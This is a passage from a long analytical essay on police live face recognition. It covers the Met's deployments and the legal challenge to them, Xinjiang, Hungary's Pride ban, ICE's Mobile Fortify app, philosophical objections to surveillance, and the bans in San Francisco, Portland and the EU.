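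Croydon may well have improved somewhat without face recognition. The Met chose it partly because it was a crime hotspot, and places picked after an unusually bad period often improve on their own. Neighbourhood police also joined the operations, and officers on a street may deter crime even without a camera. In January 2026, Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop* reported that the Met credited face recognition with part of a fall in murders across London. If serious violence was falling across the city, Croydon's improvement may have been part of that trend.

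The cameras were also on for only about 100 hours, judging by the rate of one arrest every 35 minutes, or a little over 2% of the six months. They could still have reduced crime outside those hours, because someone in custody cannot rob people the next day and 61% of the offences linked to the arrests took place in Croydon. Thieves who did not know when the cameras were on may also have stayed away, though some may have gone to another high street instead.

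The Met already has most of what it needs for a proper test. It divides London into a fixed grid of hexagons, each 400 metres across, and scores them for crime to identify hotspots. It could compare the change in Croydon with the change in hexagons that had similar scores but no cameras, much as Johnson and colleagues compared American cities. It could also list suitable hotspots and choose at random which get cameras first. Until it does something like this, nobody can say how much of the 10.5%, if any, is due to the cameras. The Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, repeated the figure in November 2026 when it announced plans for new laws.

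### Shaun Thompson's stop and the High Court

On 23 February 2024, Shaun Thompson walked past the cameras near London Bridge. The software matched him to a picture of his brother, who was on the watchlist and wanted for breaching bail after an allegation that he had seriously injured Thompson. Officers stopped Thompson.

The judgment says the officers doubted Thompson was the man on the list but questioned him anyway and made him prove who he was. When he refused to give his fingerprints, they threatened to arrest him. According to South West Londoner, they held him for 30 minutes although he had shown them several identity documents.

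Brothers can look very alike, so better software might have made the same mistake. The officers' behaviour is harder to excuse. The Met says a trained person always makes the decision, but these officers had doubts and still expected Thompson to clear himself. The six conversations in the Met's later report were short and much less serious, but they do not guarantee that future stops will be short.

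In December 2024 the Met agreed to pay Thompson to settle his claim over the stop. By then he and Carlo had also challenged the policy the Met had introduced that September. They relied on the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life, free expression and peaceful assembly. The state may interfere with these rights only under rules clear enough to prevent arbitrary decisions. Thompson and Carlo argued that the policy failed this test because it let officers put cameras almost anywhere busy.

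The argument had already succeeded in 2020, in a case Ed Bridges brought against South Wales Police. The Court of Appeal ruled that the force had left too much to its officers' discretion, because its rules did not specify who could be put on a watchlist or where the cameras could be used.

On 21 April 2026 the High Court rejected the new claim. Holgate and Farbey found that the Met's rules on purposes, watchlists and locations, taken together, did not let officers make these decisions arbitrarily. Under the policy, an area counts as a crime hotspot if its crime rate, or the rate at which crime is rising, is in the top quarter for its part of London. Martin Utley, a mathematician hired by the claimants, estimated that this would allow cameras on or near 62% of London's roads. The Met said that the usable parts of crime hotspots, excluding rivers, gardens and private buildings, made up only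 7.6% of London's area. The judges refused to admit Utley's reports because the area a policy covers does not determine whether its rules are clear.

This is legally sound, but it makes the ruling much less useful for an ethical argument. If a policy put a camera on every street in London, people could predict exactly what would happen to them and might still have good reason to object. The judges said they were not deciding whether the police ought to use the technology.

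The judges left several other questions open. The claimants did not argue that the cameras were unnecessary or disproportionate, so the court did not consider either point. It found that the claimants had "no more than faintly asserted" racial discrimination. Some watchlists were exactly the same size, and the judges accepted that the police might have used one list at two places, but they said this concerned how officers applied the policy. They also declined to speculate about permanent cameras or links to ordinary security cameras. William Page, a legal academic writing for the law blog Inforrm, concluded that the legality of the Met's practice rests on an incomplete analysis.

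Both claimants said they would appeal, according to GB News' *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition*. Mark Rowley, the Met's commissioner, greatly overstated what the decision settled when he said afterwards that the question was no longer whether to use live face recognition but "why we would choose not to".

### The government's plan for a law

No Act of Parliament deals specifically with live face recognition, so the police rely on their general powers, data protection law and their own policies. The London Assembly's *New report by Zoë Garbett AM urges immediate pause* (February 2026) presented the Green politician's case for stopping the expansion, partly on the grounds that the Met lacked clear legal authority. The High Court later held that the existing rules were enough, but the government still wants new ones.

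On 4 November 2026, after a public consultation, the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026) promised a statute covering police and other public bodies, and an independent watchdog to check that they followed it. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) says the watchdog could, in extreme cases, ask a court to stop a force from using the technology. The police could use only software that had passed independent tests for bias, and businesses would have their own code.

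Neil Basu, a former head of counter-terrorism policing, supported the plan and compared live face recognition to fingerprints and DNA. The trade body techUK welcomed clearer rules. William Webster, who oversees police use of these technologies as Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, gave a more cautious welcome in *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026). He asked how the law would measure necessity and proportionality, who would decide whether each use worked, and whether the watchdog would have enough money. Civil liberties groups called the technology "intrusive" and "indiscriminate", according to TechRadar's *Civil liberty groups say the UK police's live facial recognition tech*.

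One of the proposed safeguards may not restrict the police much. The law would let them use the cameras only when they believe that wanted people "could be present in an area". A typical watchlist has more than 15,000 people on it, so this is true of almost any busy street in London, and the average deployment finds about nine people on the list. A stricter law would make the police name the people they expect to find and give their reasons, or would limit the length of the list.

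The Met is expanding its use of live face recognition before the new law is in place. In June 2026, SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reported plans to put cameras on lampposts and similar structures in the West End and Soho by the end of the year. In October, Crow's Nest's *Met Police deploys live facial recognition* (2026) listed reports that permanent cameras would start scanning shoppers on Oxford Street in December. In November, the Met announced that 100 officers were trying out handheld face recognition, which Big Brother Watch (2026) criticised because officers can scan people without their consent. Parliament may therefore end up regulating a network that already exists, and voting to remove cameras will be harder than voting against them beforehand would have been.

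### Whether scanning everyone is a search of everyone

People were arguing about live face recognition long before the software worked well. In *Ethical aspects of facial recognition systems in public places* (2004), the philosopher Philip Brey examined early attempts to add face recognition to security cameras in city centres and airports. He identified problems of error, privacy and function creep, in which a system gradually acquires new uses, and asked whether they outweighed the gain in security.

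By the Met's figures, error is now a much smaller problem than Brey could have expected. Function creep looks more serious, since the Met has expanded from vans to lampposts and handheld devices in little more than a year. It has announced these changes, and most serve the same purpose in more places. But they fit Hartzog and colleagues' prediction that operators will keep adding face recognition when each addition is easy.

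The privacy objection would remain even if the system never made a mistake. Big Brother Watch says that live face recognition "treats millions of innocent people like suspects". The police made 962 arrests and scanned about 3,270 faces for each one. They did not ask permission from the people they scanned, nearly all of whom they had no reason to suspect.

Avoiding the cameras can attract police attention. Carlo told the court she had seen officers stop people for covering their faces, and that one officer had called it "suspicious activity" while admitting it was legal. The judges did not rule on this because it concerned officers' conduct rather than the content of the policy. If such stops are common, the signs around the cameras give people much less choice than they appear to.

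Defenders of the cameras can reply that calling this a search is an exaggeration, since no officer learns who a passer-by is unless the software reports a match. In the Bridges case, the Court of Appeal said the effect was negligible for someone who was not on the list and was not stopped by the police. It added that the number of people in that position did not give the effect more weight, which the later judgment summarises as "judgment not multiplication".

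This is a good answer to anyone who simply multiplies a tiny harm by three million, because if passers-by lose almost nothing, a large crowd of them may not lose much either. But it leaves out the power that a large network of cameras would give the police. One van on one afternoon gives them little power over the city, while permanent cameras on every high street would let them find almost anyone they chose to add to the list. Each scan would be just as brief, and the software would delete templates just as quickly, so looking at what happened to one person on one day would not reveal the danger.

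Gikay, a law lecturer, opposes calls to ban police use because the cameras can help to find terrorists, missing children and people at risk of harming themselves. Gikay also argues that it is inconsistent to worry about live face recognition while tolerating ordinary security cameras and data collection by technology companies. This second argument is weak, because people may put up with those things without approving of them, and an ordinary camera does not check everyone it films against a list. Even the judges who ruled for the police accepted that live face recognition is more intrusive than filming.

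Gikay's proposals for a law are more persuasive. A court or another independent body would have to approve each deployment, because the police should not judge whether their own operation is proportionate. The police could look only for people suspected of crimes with a maximum sentence of more than about three years. That limit would still cover theft, which has a maximum of seven years in England. A list of named offences would do more to keep minor thieves off watchlists.

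The lawyer Marcus Smith and the philosopher Seumas Miller offer a more careful defence in *The ethical application of biometric facial recognition technology* (2021). They start from a presumption that a liberal state should not monitor its citizens, which the state can override for a specific purpose if the monitoring is necessary, proportionate, kept to a minimum and subject to proper accountability. They think that matching faces in public against a watchlist of terrorists or suspected terrorists is morally acceptable, because the right to life generally outweighs the right to privacy. They doubt that intrusive surveillance of a "petty thief" would be acceptable.

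Smith and Miller also argue that privacy is not only a matter for individuals, because a state that infringes the privacy of a whole population can gain so much power over citizens that it undermines democracy. They warn that governments tend to widen the purpose of security measures from terrorism to serious crime, and then to crime in general. The Met's policy is already most of the way to covering crime in general, since the offences that can put someone on a hotspot watchlist include theft, fraud, damage to property and immigration offences.

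Their defence therefore supports a much narrower practice than London's. It could justify a van outside a station with a list of people wanted for rape, murder or serious assault, after someone outside the police had approved it. It does not easily justify scanning tens of thousands of shoppers to find suspected shoplifters. Nor does it justify permanent cameras whose main advantage is that officers can use them more often, unless the Met can show that they prevent serious crime. The Met could start by making a proper comparison for Croydon.

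Smith and Miller also say that citizens should be well informed and should have consented to the specific use. In a crowd, this can only mean consent through public debate and legislation, not each person's agreement. The Met says that 85% of Londoners support the cameras, but the BBC reports that respondents were asked about finding serious and violent criminals, people wanted by the courts and people at risk to themselves. *'Orwellian mass surveillance'* (Jaffer, August 2026) reported polling in which most Londoners had concerns, including about errors, racial bias and privacy. These results are compatible, since someone can want the police to catch a rapist this way and still worry about who else they will look for.

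A law could reflect both views by limiting watchlists to named serious offences and missing people, and by capping the number of cameras and the hours they run. The cap matters because once cameras are everywhere, a later government could lengthen the watchlists just by changing the rules. If Parliament had allowed only occasional vans, that government would first have to build a camera network.

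## Tracking a population: Xinjiang and the identification of protesters

London's cameras compare the faces of passers-by with a list and discard nearly all of them. Critics of face recognition fear a government that puts everyone on such a list. The Chinese government has come closest to this in Xinjiang, the north-western region where most Uyghurs live. But the police there also used many other tools, so claims about what face recognition contributed need some care.

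### What leaked files and software show

From about 2017 the Chinese authorities detained perhaps a million or more Uyghurs and other Muslims in Xinjiang, in what the government called vocational training centres. It said it was fighting terrorism. In August 2022 the United Nations human rights office concluded that the detentions might amount to crimes against humanity.

Outsiders cannot investigate freely in Xinjiang, so much of the evidence comes from leaked documents, former detainees and the software itself. For *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), Human Rights Watch reverse engineered a phone app that police used with the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a system that pools data about residents and flags people for officers to investigate. The app prompted officers to record details such as a person's blood type and unusual electricity use, and it flagged WhatsApp and dozens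 of other common programs as suspicious. The platform also received data from checkpoints, some of which had face recognition cameras or devices that read the identifiers of passing phones.

The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published leaked police bulletins the same year. In one week of June 2017 the platform listed 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious. Police sent 15,683 of them to the camps and detained another 706 on criminal grounds.

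In February 2019 Victor Gevers, a Dutch security researcher, found an unprotected database belonging to SenseNets, a Chinese face recognition company. It held the names, identity numbers and addresses of more than 2.5 million people, and about 6.7 million locations recorded in 24 hours, some with labels such as "mosque" or "hotel". That is fewer than three sightings per person on average, which is far from continuous tracking but could be enough to show who had gone to pray.

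IPVM, an American research group that covers the surveillance industry, found a 2018 report in which Huawei recorded that software from Megvii had passed a test of a "Uyghur alarm", meant to flag Uyghur faces. Huawei said this was only a test. But Paul Mozur of *The New York Times* had already reported in 2019 that police in Sanmenxia, a city in central China, had used software 500,000 times in a month to check whether residents were Uyghurs.

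An alarm of this kind is a form of face analysis, and Stark's charge of racial sorting applies to it more than to any phone lock. Better accuracy would only make it more oppressive. Ordinary face templates contain enough information to sort people this way, but a law could ban the alarms without banning face matching.

### What the police could do without it

Much of the repression in Xinjiang did not need face recognition. The authorities sent more than a million officials to stay in people's homes and report on the residents. They also collected DNA and recruited large numbers of police. In Urumqi, the regional capital, police searched 1.2 million phones nearly 11 million times over nine months in 2017 and 2018, according to a Human Rights Watch investigation. They found files from a list of banned material on about 1,400 of the phones.

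Human Rights Watch also examined a leaked list of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu prefecture whom the platform had flagged. The reasons included studying the Quran, repeatedly switching off a phone and getting calls from relatives abroad. Police could learn all of this from phone records and informants. Human Rights Watch first reported that the police app used Megvii's face recognition, but later issued a correction saying that this part of the code did not work.

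Face recognition mainly let the police match a person on camera to a file they already held, even if the person had left their phone at home or borrowed someone else's identity card. It also let a few officers check far more people than they could have recognised themselves. Without it, people could more easily have passed through checkpoints or visited a mosque unnoticed. The camps and most of the reasons for sending people to them would still have existed. Nobody can say how many people were detained or avoided detention because of face recognition, since the police used it together with other tools.

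The most detailed leaks describe 2017 to 2019, so there is much weaker evidence about how police in Xinjiang use face recognition in 2026. The government said in December 2019 that everyone in the centres had "graduated", although many families say their relatives went to prison instead. Associated Press journalists who visited in 2021 found fewer checkpoints, less razor wire, and control that was harder to see. Fewer checkpoints may mean that the authorities have relaxed their control, or that they no longer need to stop people to identify them.

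### Chinese police purchases before and after unrest

A study of the rest of China provides better evidence about what the technology itself does. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) asked whether local police buy face recognition because of unrest, and whether unrest falls afterwards. They collected 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 from a database of world news. They also searched almost three million government contracts for deals with 7,837 Chinese face recognition companies. One contract, with a police department in Heilongjiang province, required a system that could cover at least 30 million people.

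The researchers compared each prefecture, a unit of local government, with itself over time, while allowing for changes that affected the whole country. Police bought more face recognition in the quarter after unrest. A rise in unrest of one standard deviation, a measure of how much the figures usually vary, preceded a rise in purchases of about 0.2 standard deviations. Purchases were only slightly higher in the quarters before the unrest, so the police seem to have been reacting to it. They also bought more high-resolution cameras.

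A boom or a slump might cause both unrest and spending, so Beraja and colleagues also looked at unrest that depended on the weather. Thunder or heavy rain can affect whether people turn out on a day when others are protesting elsewhere in China, but it is unlikely to affect police budgets the way a slump might. Purchases also rose after this unrest, by somewhat more than in the first comparison.

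Finding out whether the purchases worked was harder. Police buy the software where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make it look useless even if it helped. Beraja and colleagues therefore asked whether weather that usually brings people out had a smaller effect in places whose police had already bought more of it. Their main estimate can be written as:

effect of favourable weather on unrest = 0.92 − 0.23 × *A*

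Here *A* is the amount of face recognition the police had already bought, in standard deviations above the average. In a prefecture with an average amount, the effect is 0.92. With one standard deviation more, it is 0.69, about a quarter less. When police had bought both cameras and face recognition, the reduction was more than half. Cameras alone brought no such reduction, which suggests that the software mattered, not only the cameras.

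Purchases by hospitals, schools and other public bodies did not produce a clear reduction, so competent, modern local government probably doesn't fully explain the result. Places with a recent history of unrest did not respond differently to the weather either. These checks make it more likely that police use of the technology caused the reduction.

The evidence still has gaps. The main estimate would be significant only at the fairly lenient 10% level, although it becomes somewhat stronger with more controls. The researchers counted contracts with face recognition companies, not searches, so they could not see what the police did with the software. Only about a quarter of the events were protests, and news reports miss many events in a country that censors its press. The results were similar for protests, demands and threats, which makes censorship a less likely explanation but does not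 rule it out. The study also provides little evidence about Xinjiang, because the main analysis left out contracts signed by provincial governments, which accounted for almost 40% of the police contracts there.

Beraja and colleagues provide good evidence that face recognition can help a government suppress unrest more than cameras alone do, though they do not claim that China owes its political stability mainly to AI. They also found that companies produced about 49% more software in the two years after their first police contract in a restless area, including products for ordinary businesses, and became about three times as likely to start exporting. The contracts therefore helped to build the commercial industry as well as helping the police control people.

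### Hungary's ban on Pride

China's government could already imprison its critics before it bought face recognition software. In a democracy, courts and elections might prevent the same misuse. Hungary, a member of the European Union, tested those safeguards in 2025 when it allowed police to use face recognition to identify people at banned Pride events.

Viktor Orbán's governing majority introduced a bill on 17 March to ban assemblies that breached Hungary's 2021 restrictions on showing homosexuality to children. Parliament passed it within a day, and it took effect on 15 April, according to the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Legislative bullying of protesters* (2025). The main target was Pride, the annual march for LGBTQ rights. People who attended a banned march could be fined up to 200,000 forints, about €500. The bill's explanatory text, in the Hungarian Parliament's *a gyülekezési jogról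 szóló 2018. évi LV. törvénynek a gyermekek védelmével összefüggő* (2025), describes the offence as taking part in an assembly after police at the scene have said it is banned.

Hungarian police could already use face recognition for petty offences that carried a jail term. Civic Space Watch's *HUNGARY* reports that the new law extended this power to every petty offence, including offences unrelated to Pride, such as jaywalking. In the Hungarian Helsinki Committee's *Submission to the UN Special Rapporteur on Freedom of Peaceful Assembly*, three rights groups objected that the police could now capture and keep the biometric data of peaceful demonstrators who had done nothing wrong.

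Police send a picture to a system run by the Hungarian Institute for Forensic Sciences, and the system searches for a match. The civil liberties group Liberties argues that the direct connection makes this "real-time" identification, which EU law restricts much more tightly than later searches. The difference may matter little to someone deciding whether to march, because the risk of being fined a month later is also a reason to stay at home.

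The police banned Budapest Pride, but the city's mayor backed the march and it went ahead in June 2025. Czene (2026) reports in *A rendőrség feltehetőleg a kormányváltás miatt nem tiltotta meg a Budapest Pride-ot* that it was the largest ever, and that the organisers put the crowd at 350,000 to 400,000. In July the police said they would not punish people for attending, so the threatened mass fines never came, though prosecutors later charged the mayor. Biometric Update's *Hungary law permitting live facial recognition at outlawed Pride event challenged* describes a further threat to prosecute people who attended a march in the southern city of Pécs.

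Péter Magyar replaced Orbán as prime minister after the election of April 2026. The police allowed that year's Budapest Pride, although the ban was still law on the day of the march. Szabolcs Hegyi, a lawyer at the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union, told Czene he suspected that Orbán had ordered the ban on the 2025 march and that the change of government explained why the 2026 march was not banned. Earlier in June, according to RTL's *A Pride-törvény módosítását és az azonos neműek házasságát is megvitatná a kormány* (2026), Magyar had said that the police could have allowed the 2025 march too, and that he was ready to amend the law if civil groups thought it necessary. Several of these groups proposed changes, which the Hungarian Helsinki Committee's *A gyülekezési joggal kapcsolatos jogszabály-módosítási javaslatok* (2026) sets out.

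In October 2026 Hungary's parliament removed the "propaganda" restrictions from the 2021 law, according to Meduza's *Hungary’s parliament removes Viktor Orbán-era LGBTQ ‘propaganda’ restrictions* (2026). This takes away the police's main reason for banning Pride. But the rules on face searches are in other statutes, so changing the 2021 law would not by itself stop the police from using such searches for petty offences. A month before the vote, Human Rights Watch's *Reforms to Hungary's Anti-LGBT Laws Welcome, but More to Do* (2026) welcomed the reforms but said more was needed.

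Hungary is good evidence that a legislature in an EU country can very quickly turn an existing police face recognition system on peaceful marchers, and also evidence that an election can stop this. The technology did not keep Hungary's government in power, an important difference from what critics fear in China.

### An American app for checking faces in the street

The United States did not pass a law like Hungary's, but in June 2025 the technology news site 404 Media reported that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests people for deportation, was using an app called Mobile Fortify. An officer points a phone at someone, and the app searches for their face in government records, including photographs that border officers take of travellers. Techdirt's *ICE Using Repurposed Border Facial Recognition Tech To ID Protesters* (2025) criticised the use of a border tool on people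 in American streets.

The Department of Homeland Security approved the app itself, without a vote in Congress. According to a department document obtained by 404 Media, people could not refuse a scan, and the government would keep the photographs for 15 years, even those of citizens. The border agency, by contrast, deletes citizens' airport photographs within hours. In January 2026, Illinois and Chicago said in a lawsuit that officers had used the app more than 100,000 times.

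The department says that its use is lawful and that the app requires a close match. But Bennie Thompson, a Democratic congressman, said ICE officials had told his staff that a match was a "definitive" finding of someone's status, and that an officer could ignore a birth certificate that contradicted it. In Oregon, officers scanned a detained woman twice and got two different names. If Thompson's account is right, ICE gives a match more weight than most American police departments' written policies do, and the person cannot correct a wrong match before officers take them away.

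There is less evidence about the use of face recognition on protesters. Nicole Cleland, who had been observing immigration officers in Minnesota, said in a court declaration in January 2026 that an officer addressed her by name and told her he had face recognition. Three days later she lost her membership of a scheme for faster border checks. Officers might have found her name from her car's number plate, and the timing does not prove that she lost the membership because of the encounter. In Maine, an officer told an observer that she would be added to a database of domestic terrorists, but the department said it had no such database. Neither case shows that the government is cataloguing protesters, but people deciding whether to watch an arrest have to take such statements from officers seriously.

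By the summer of 2026 ICE was planning to share the technology much more widely. *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* (Cox, 2026) reported that more than a thousand local agencies might get an app that checks a person's immigration status. *Unearthed docs show ICE plans to arm police with 'flawed' facial recognition* (Raw Story, 2026) put the number at over 1,200 police departments in 32 states, with a database of 250 million records. Some local police already had access, according to *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* (Anderson, 2026). The 1,200 figure describes planned access rather than current use, but the plan would let officers run these searches at ordinary traffic stops.

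This is the best example so far of a mild use leading to a serious one. Travellers stood in front of a camera so that an officer could check their passport, and the government then used the collection to identify people who were not travelling. The change required a central database and an agency free to search it for a new purpose, but it did not require the public to get used to face recognition first.

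### Whether people stay away from lawful protests

A government can deter protest without fining anyone if people stay at home because they expect cameras to identify them. This effect is hard to measure because nobody counts the people who would have come. Beraja and colleagues found less unrest where police had bought face recognition, but they could not tell whether people were afraid to join in or police had arrested the organisers beforehand. Their data also include many events that Chinese law would not have allowed.

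The London Policing Ethics Panel, which advises the city's mayor, surveyed more than 1,000 Londoners for a 2019 report on live face recognition. Among those aged 16 to 24, 38% said they would stay away from events where police used it. But people often do not act as they say they will in surveys, and an "event" could be a concert as well as a protest. The figure is therefore better evidence that many young people dislike the cameras than that protests would shrink by a third.

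Daragh Murray, Pete Fussey and colleagues (2024) interviewed people in Uganda and Zimbabwe, including activists and journalists, who said that surveillance had made them more careful about whom they met and what they said. Their accounts are credible, but they concern surveillance of every kind, including phone tapping and informants, so they cannot show how much face recognition adds to this caution.

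In Budapest, by contrast, a record crowd marched despite an explicit threat of face searches and fines. Many people probably joined because of the ban. The crowd's size also protected its members, because the police would struggle to fine everyone. The threat may still have kept some people at home, such as a teacher afraid of losing their job or a teenager afraid of their parents finding out. A march of 200 in a small town would offer less protection, so the Budapest turnout is a poor guide to what people in small towns would do.

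Researchers could test this better by asking the same people which meetings and marches they attended, both before and after police introduce the cameras, and repeating the survey in a city without cameras. It is reasonable to think that face recognition deters some lawful protest, especially where people fear punishment, but nobody has a good estimate of how much.

### Objections to surveillance that works perfectly

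Three philosophical arguments would apply even if the software never confused two people. The oldest concerns how perfect enforcement affects a person's reasons for acting. Before making it, Hale (2005), in *Identity Crisis*, rejects two more familiar complaints. Hale finds the privacy complaint weak because the software only connects information that is already public. Hale also dismisses the complaint that people lose the freedom to break the law, because a nearly just society need not protect that freedom. Critics could point to possible abuse, but Hale thought they lacked convincing evidence of it, a reply that is much harder to defend after the use of face recognition in Xinjiang and Hungary.

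Hale's own argument uses the example of Fred, who is tempted to have an affair. If nobody is likely to find out, Fred has to ask himself whether the affair would be right, but if cameras are certain to expose him, he only has to ask whether it is worth the penalty. Drawing on Kant, Hale says that people are free when they act on principles they have chosen for themselves, and that constant enforcement replaces this choice with a calculation. It also prevents others from recognising the choice, because a husband cannot prove that he was faithful out of love when everyone knows he was being watched.

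This is a real loss, but Hale overstates it. People who work under a camera can still choose not to steal because it is wrong, and most of them probably never think about the camera. Hale admits that a watched person could still ask the moral question. The argument also assumes almost perfect enforcement. Hale acknowledges in a note that the argument applies to almost any biometric tracking, and a phone that reported every movement to the police would affect Fred in the same way. Hale's objection is therefore to a state that sees and punishes everything, and face recognition is only one way to build such a state.

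Kaplan is more concerned with crowds. People at a protest, a religious service or a meeting that others look down on usually rely on most onlookers not knowing who they are. A state that records all their names makes reprisals possible, even if it threatens none. Kaplan calls this "implicit intimidation" and argues that because the state has so much more power than its citizens, it has a special duty to reassure them that they can use their rights safely. Hungary's law went further by announcing the punishment. Cleland's account from Minnesota, if accurate, is closer to implicit intimidation.

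Kaplan says that anyone who exposes people to a risk of harm must have a good purpose, need to impose the risk to achieve it, and keep the risk in proportion to the benefit. Recording everyone at a protest is unnecessary, because police who want to identify a rioter can get a warrant and search the footage afterwards, without knowing in real time who else was there. Kaplan would allow some wider surveillance if the system kept locations separate from names until a court issued a warrant, and if nobody analysed the behaviour of identifiable people.

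A right to obscurity that permits this does not justify banning the technology everywhere. But Kaplan adds that if governments are unlikely to keep such promises, it would be prudent to forbid states to combine video surveillance with face recognition at all. Part of the case for that ban is weaker than Kaplan thinks. Kaplan claims that a system can find a wanted person reliably only if most citizens' faces are in its database, but London's cameras work with a list of about 15,000 people, so police can look for a few people without enrolling everyone. Kaplan is right, though, that police would find a system that already tracks everyone more convenient, and American officers now search a database of travellers who were never suspects.

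In *Large-scale facial recognition is incompatible with a free society*, Lazar, Benn and Günther separate good uses from bad ones by their scale. They accept that unlocking a phone with your face is convenient and relatively safe, and that police can usefully search recordings for a suspect or for the victims in child abuse videos. But they say "face surveillance", which identifies many people in real time and combines results from many cameras, is intrinsically wrong.

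Lazar and colleagues give two reasons, and the first is a right to control one's own biometric data, as basic as the right to control one's own body. Someone who commits a robbery may lose this right, and a good enough cause may override it, but a small chance of catching somebody in a crowd is not enough. This right seems to forbid too much. A blind person's face recognition device also computes templates of strangers without their consent, and so does a police search of recorded footage that happens to include bystanders. Lazar and colleagues could reply that the benefits override the right in these cases, but then whether a use is acceptable depends mostly on the size of the benefit and how the data is used.

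Their second reason is better. Even if a government would never use the power to track people, "the very fact they have it makes us less free", because freedom means that others cannot interfere, not just that they probably won't. Taken literally, this standard is too strict, since any police force strong enough to stop a murderer could also arrest a protester. But the 2026 march in Budapest shows what they mean. The law still banned the march, and people marched safely because a new government chose not to apply it. They were lucky to have that government, and people who depend on such luck are less free than people protected by law.

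Lazar and colleagues also respond to the claim that face recognition is just a tool. They argue that every tool makes some things easier, and that this one makes it easier to oppress people. That is true of a searchable database connected to cameras, and the Chinese results support it. But Lazar and colleagues ask for a moratorium only on face surveillance, and their argument about power does not require one on other uses of the software.

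Governments changed their rules quickly, which critics can cite in favour of banning the technology altogether. Hungary's parliament took a day to extend face searches to marchers, and it could have repealed a total ban just as fast. But, as with London's street cameras, a state with no matching system and no searchable store of faces would have had to build them first. This is a strong reason to stop governments from building such systems for general use. It gives no comparable reason to remove face unlock from people's phones, because doing so would not have changed Hungary's forensic institute or America's border database.

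## Laws that ban the technology and laws that ban some uses

San Francisco banned its own departments from using face recognition in 2019. Portland's ban a year later also covered private businesses, while the European Union's AI Act forbids only a short list of uses. Experience with these laws is the best evidence available on whether to ban the technology or only some of its uses.

### What the three laws forbid

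San Francisco's original ordinance made it unlawful for a city department to "obtain, retain, access, or use" face recognition technology or any information obtained from it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *San Francisco Bans Facial Recognition Technology Amidst Wave of Government Scrutiny* (2019). The ordinance did not apply to private companies.

Portland's council passed two ordinances unanimously in 2020. One immediately banned city bureaus from using face recognition. The other, the City of Portland's *Chapter 34.10 Prohibit the use of Face Recognition Technologies by Private Entities*, took effect in January 2021 and bans private entities from using it in places that serve the public, such as shops and hotels. It has three exceptions: uses that other laws require, people unlocking their own phones and computers, and automatic face detection in social media apps.

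The AI Act's bans are in Article 5, which has applied since February 2025. The think tank Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the ban on live face recognition applies only if a system identifies people remotely, in real time, in a publicly accessible space and for law enforcement. Police may still use such a system for three purposes, if their country has passed a law allowing it:

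- to search for missing people and for particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation
- to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to someone's life or safety
- to find a suspect in a listed crime that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years

A judge or an independent authority must approve each use in advance. In an emergency, the police can start without approval but must request it within 24 hours. Two trained people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. London's watchlists would not comply, because they include people suspected of ordinary theft, which is not one of the listed crimes.

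Article 5 also bans building face recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping pictures from the internet, as Clearview did, or from security cameras.

| | San Francisco | Portland | EU AI Act, Article 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlocking a private phone | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Store watchlists | Allowed | Banned | Not banned |
| Searches from a photograph by local police | Banned | Banned | Not banned |
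| Live cameras run by local police | Banned | Banned | Banned, with three exceptions |
| Main penalty | Court orders against the city | At least $1,000 a day from a private violator | Fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

The Act classes most of the uses that Article 5 does not ban as "high-risk" and subjects them to other rules. An amendment has postponed those rules until December 2027, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Until then, data protection law is the main legal constraint on European shops that scan their customers. The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military or national security purposes.

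### San Francisco's trouble with iPhones

MobileSyrup reported that San Francisco's first ban technically made it illegal for city employees to use iPhones, because the phones came with Face ID.

The city's supervisors voted unanimously in December 2019 to fix this. The amended *Administrative Code* (San Francisco Board of Supervisors, 2019) lets a department keep a device with built-in face recognition if it needs the device for other essential work, did not acquire it for face recognition, cannot delete the function and does not use it. Before buying another such device, the department must state in writing that no version without the function is available, and it must certify every year that it is complying.

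A city employee may therefore carry an iPhone but has to unlock it with a passcode. This takes the employee a few extra seconds and protects nobody's obscurity, though it does little harm. The larger problem is that the ban becomes harder to enforce. When a law bans possession of a technology, an inspector only has to find the software to establish a violation. Once the city allowed employees to carry phones containing the software, somebody had to find out whether they were using it. Inspectors have to do the same under a law that bans only some uses.

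The amendment may also have unintentionally weakened the ban. It limited the prohibition to technology, and information from technology, "on City-issued software or a City-issued product or device". Read literally, this might not cover a search that another police force runs on its own computers. But the supervisors evidently meant to forbid departments from requesting such information, because the amendment excuses a department that receives it by accident only if the department did not ask for it.

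### Searches by the police force next door

San Francisco's police made such requests anyway. They asked a regional intelligence centre and the police in neighbouring Daly City for at least five matches, according to a *Washington Post* investigation described in Biometric Update's *Police in US cities that ban facial recognition asking others*. None of the searches succeeded. Police in Austin, Texas, which had also banned the technology, recorded 13 requests to a neighbouring force.

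San Francisco's police admitted getting round the ban six times, according to Biometric Update's *San Francisco police hit with lawsuit over facial recognition use*. In July 2024 the non-profit Secure Justice sued the city, alleging many violations over four years (KALW's *A recent lawsuit claims SFPD is violating facial recognition bans* (2024)). The case was still going in July 2026.

Six known searches is very few. Detectives in New York, which has about ten times as many people as San Francisco, requested 7,024 in 2018 alone. There may well have been other searches in San Francisco, since its former district attorney Chesa Boudin said that police were using the technology "but not saying they are using it". Even so, the ban seems to have prevented routine use. Nobody has measured how many crimes went unsolved because of the ban.

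The rules around the ban have weakened faster than the ban. In March 2024 San Francisco voters approved Proposition E, which exempts police drones and surveillance cameras from regulations in the same chapter of the city's code as the ban, according to San Francisco Public Press' *Provision in Megabill Could Lead to More Surveillance in SF*. The measure also lets the police use new surveillance technology for up to a year before the supervisors act. In July 2026 the supervisors were considering replacing annual surveillance audits with one every five years. The previous year's audit found that no city body was formally responsible for monitoring the technology.

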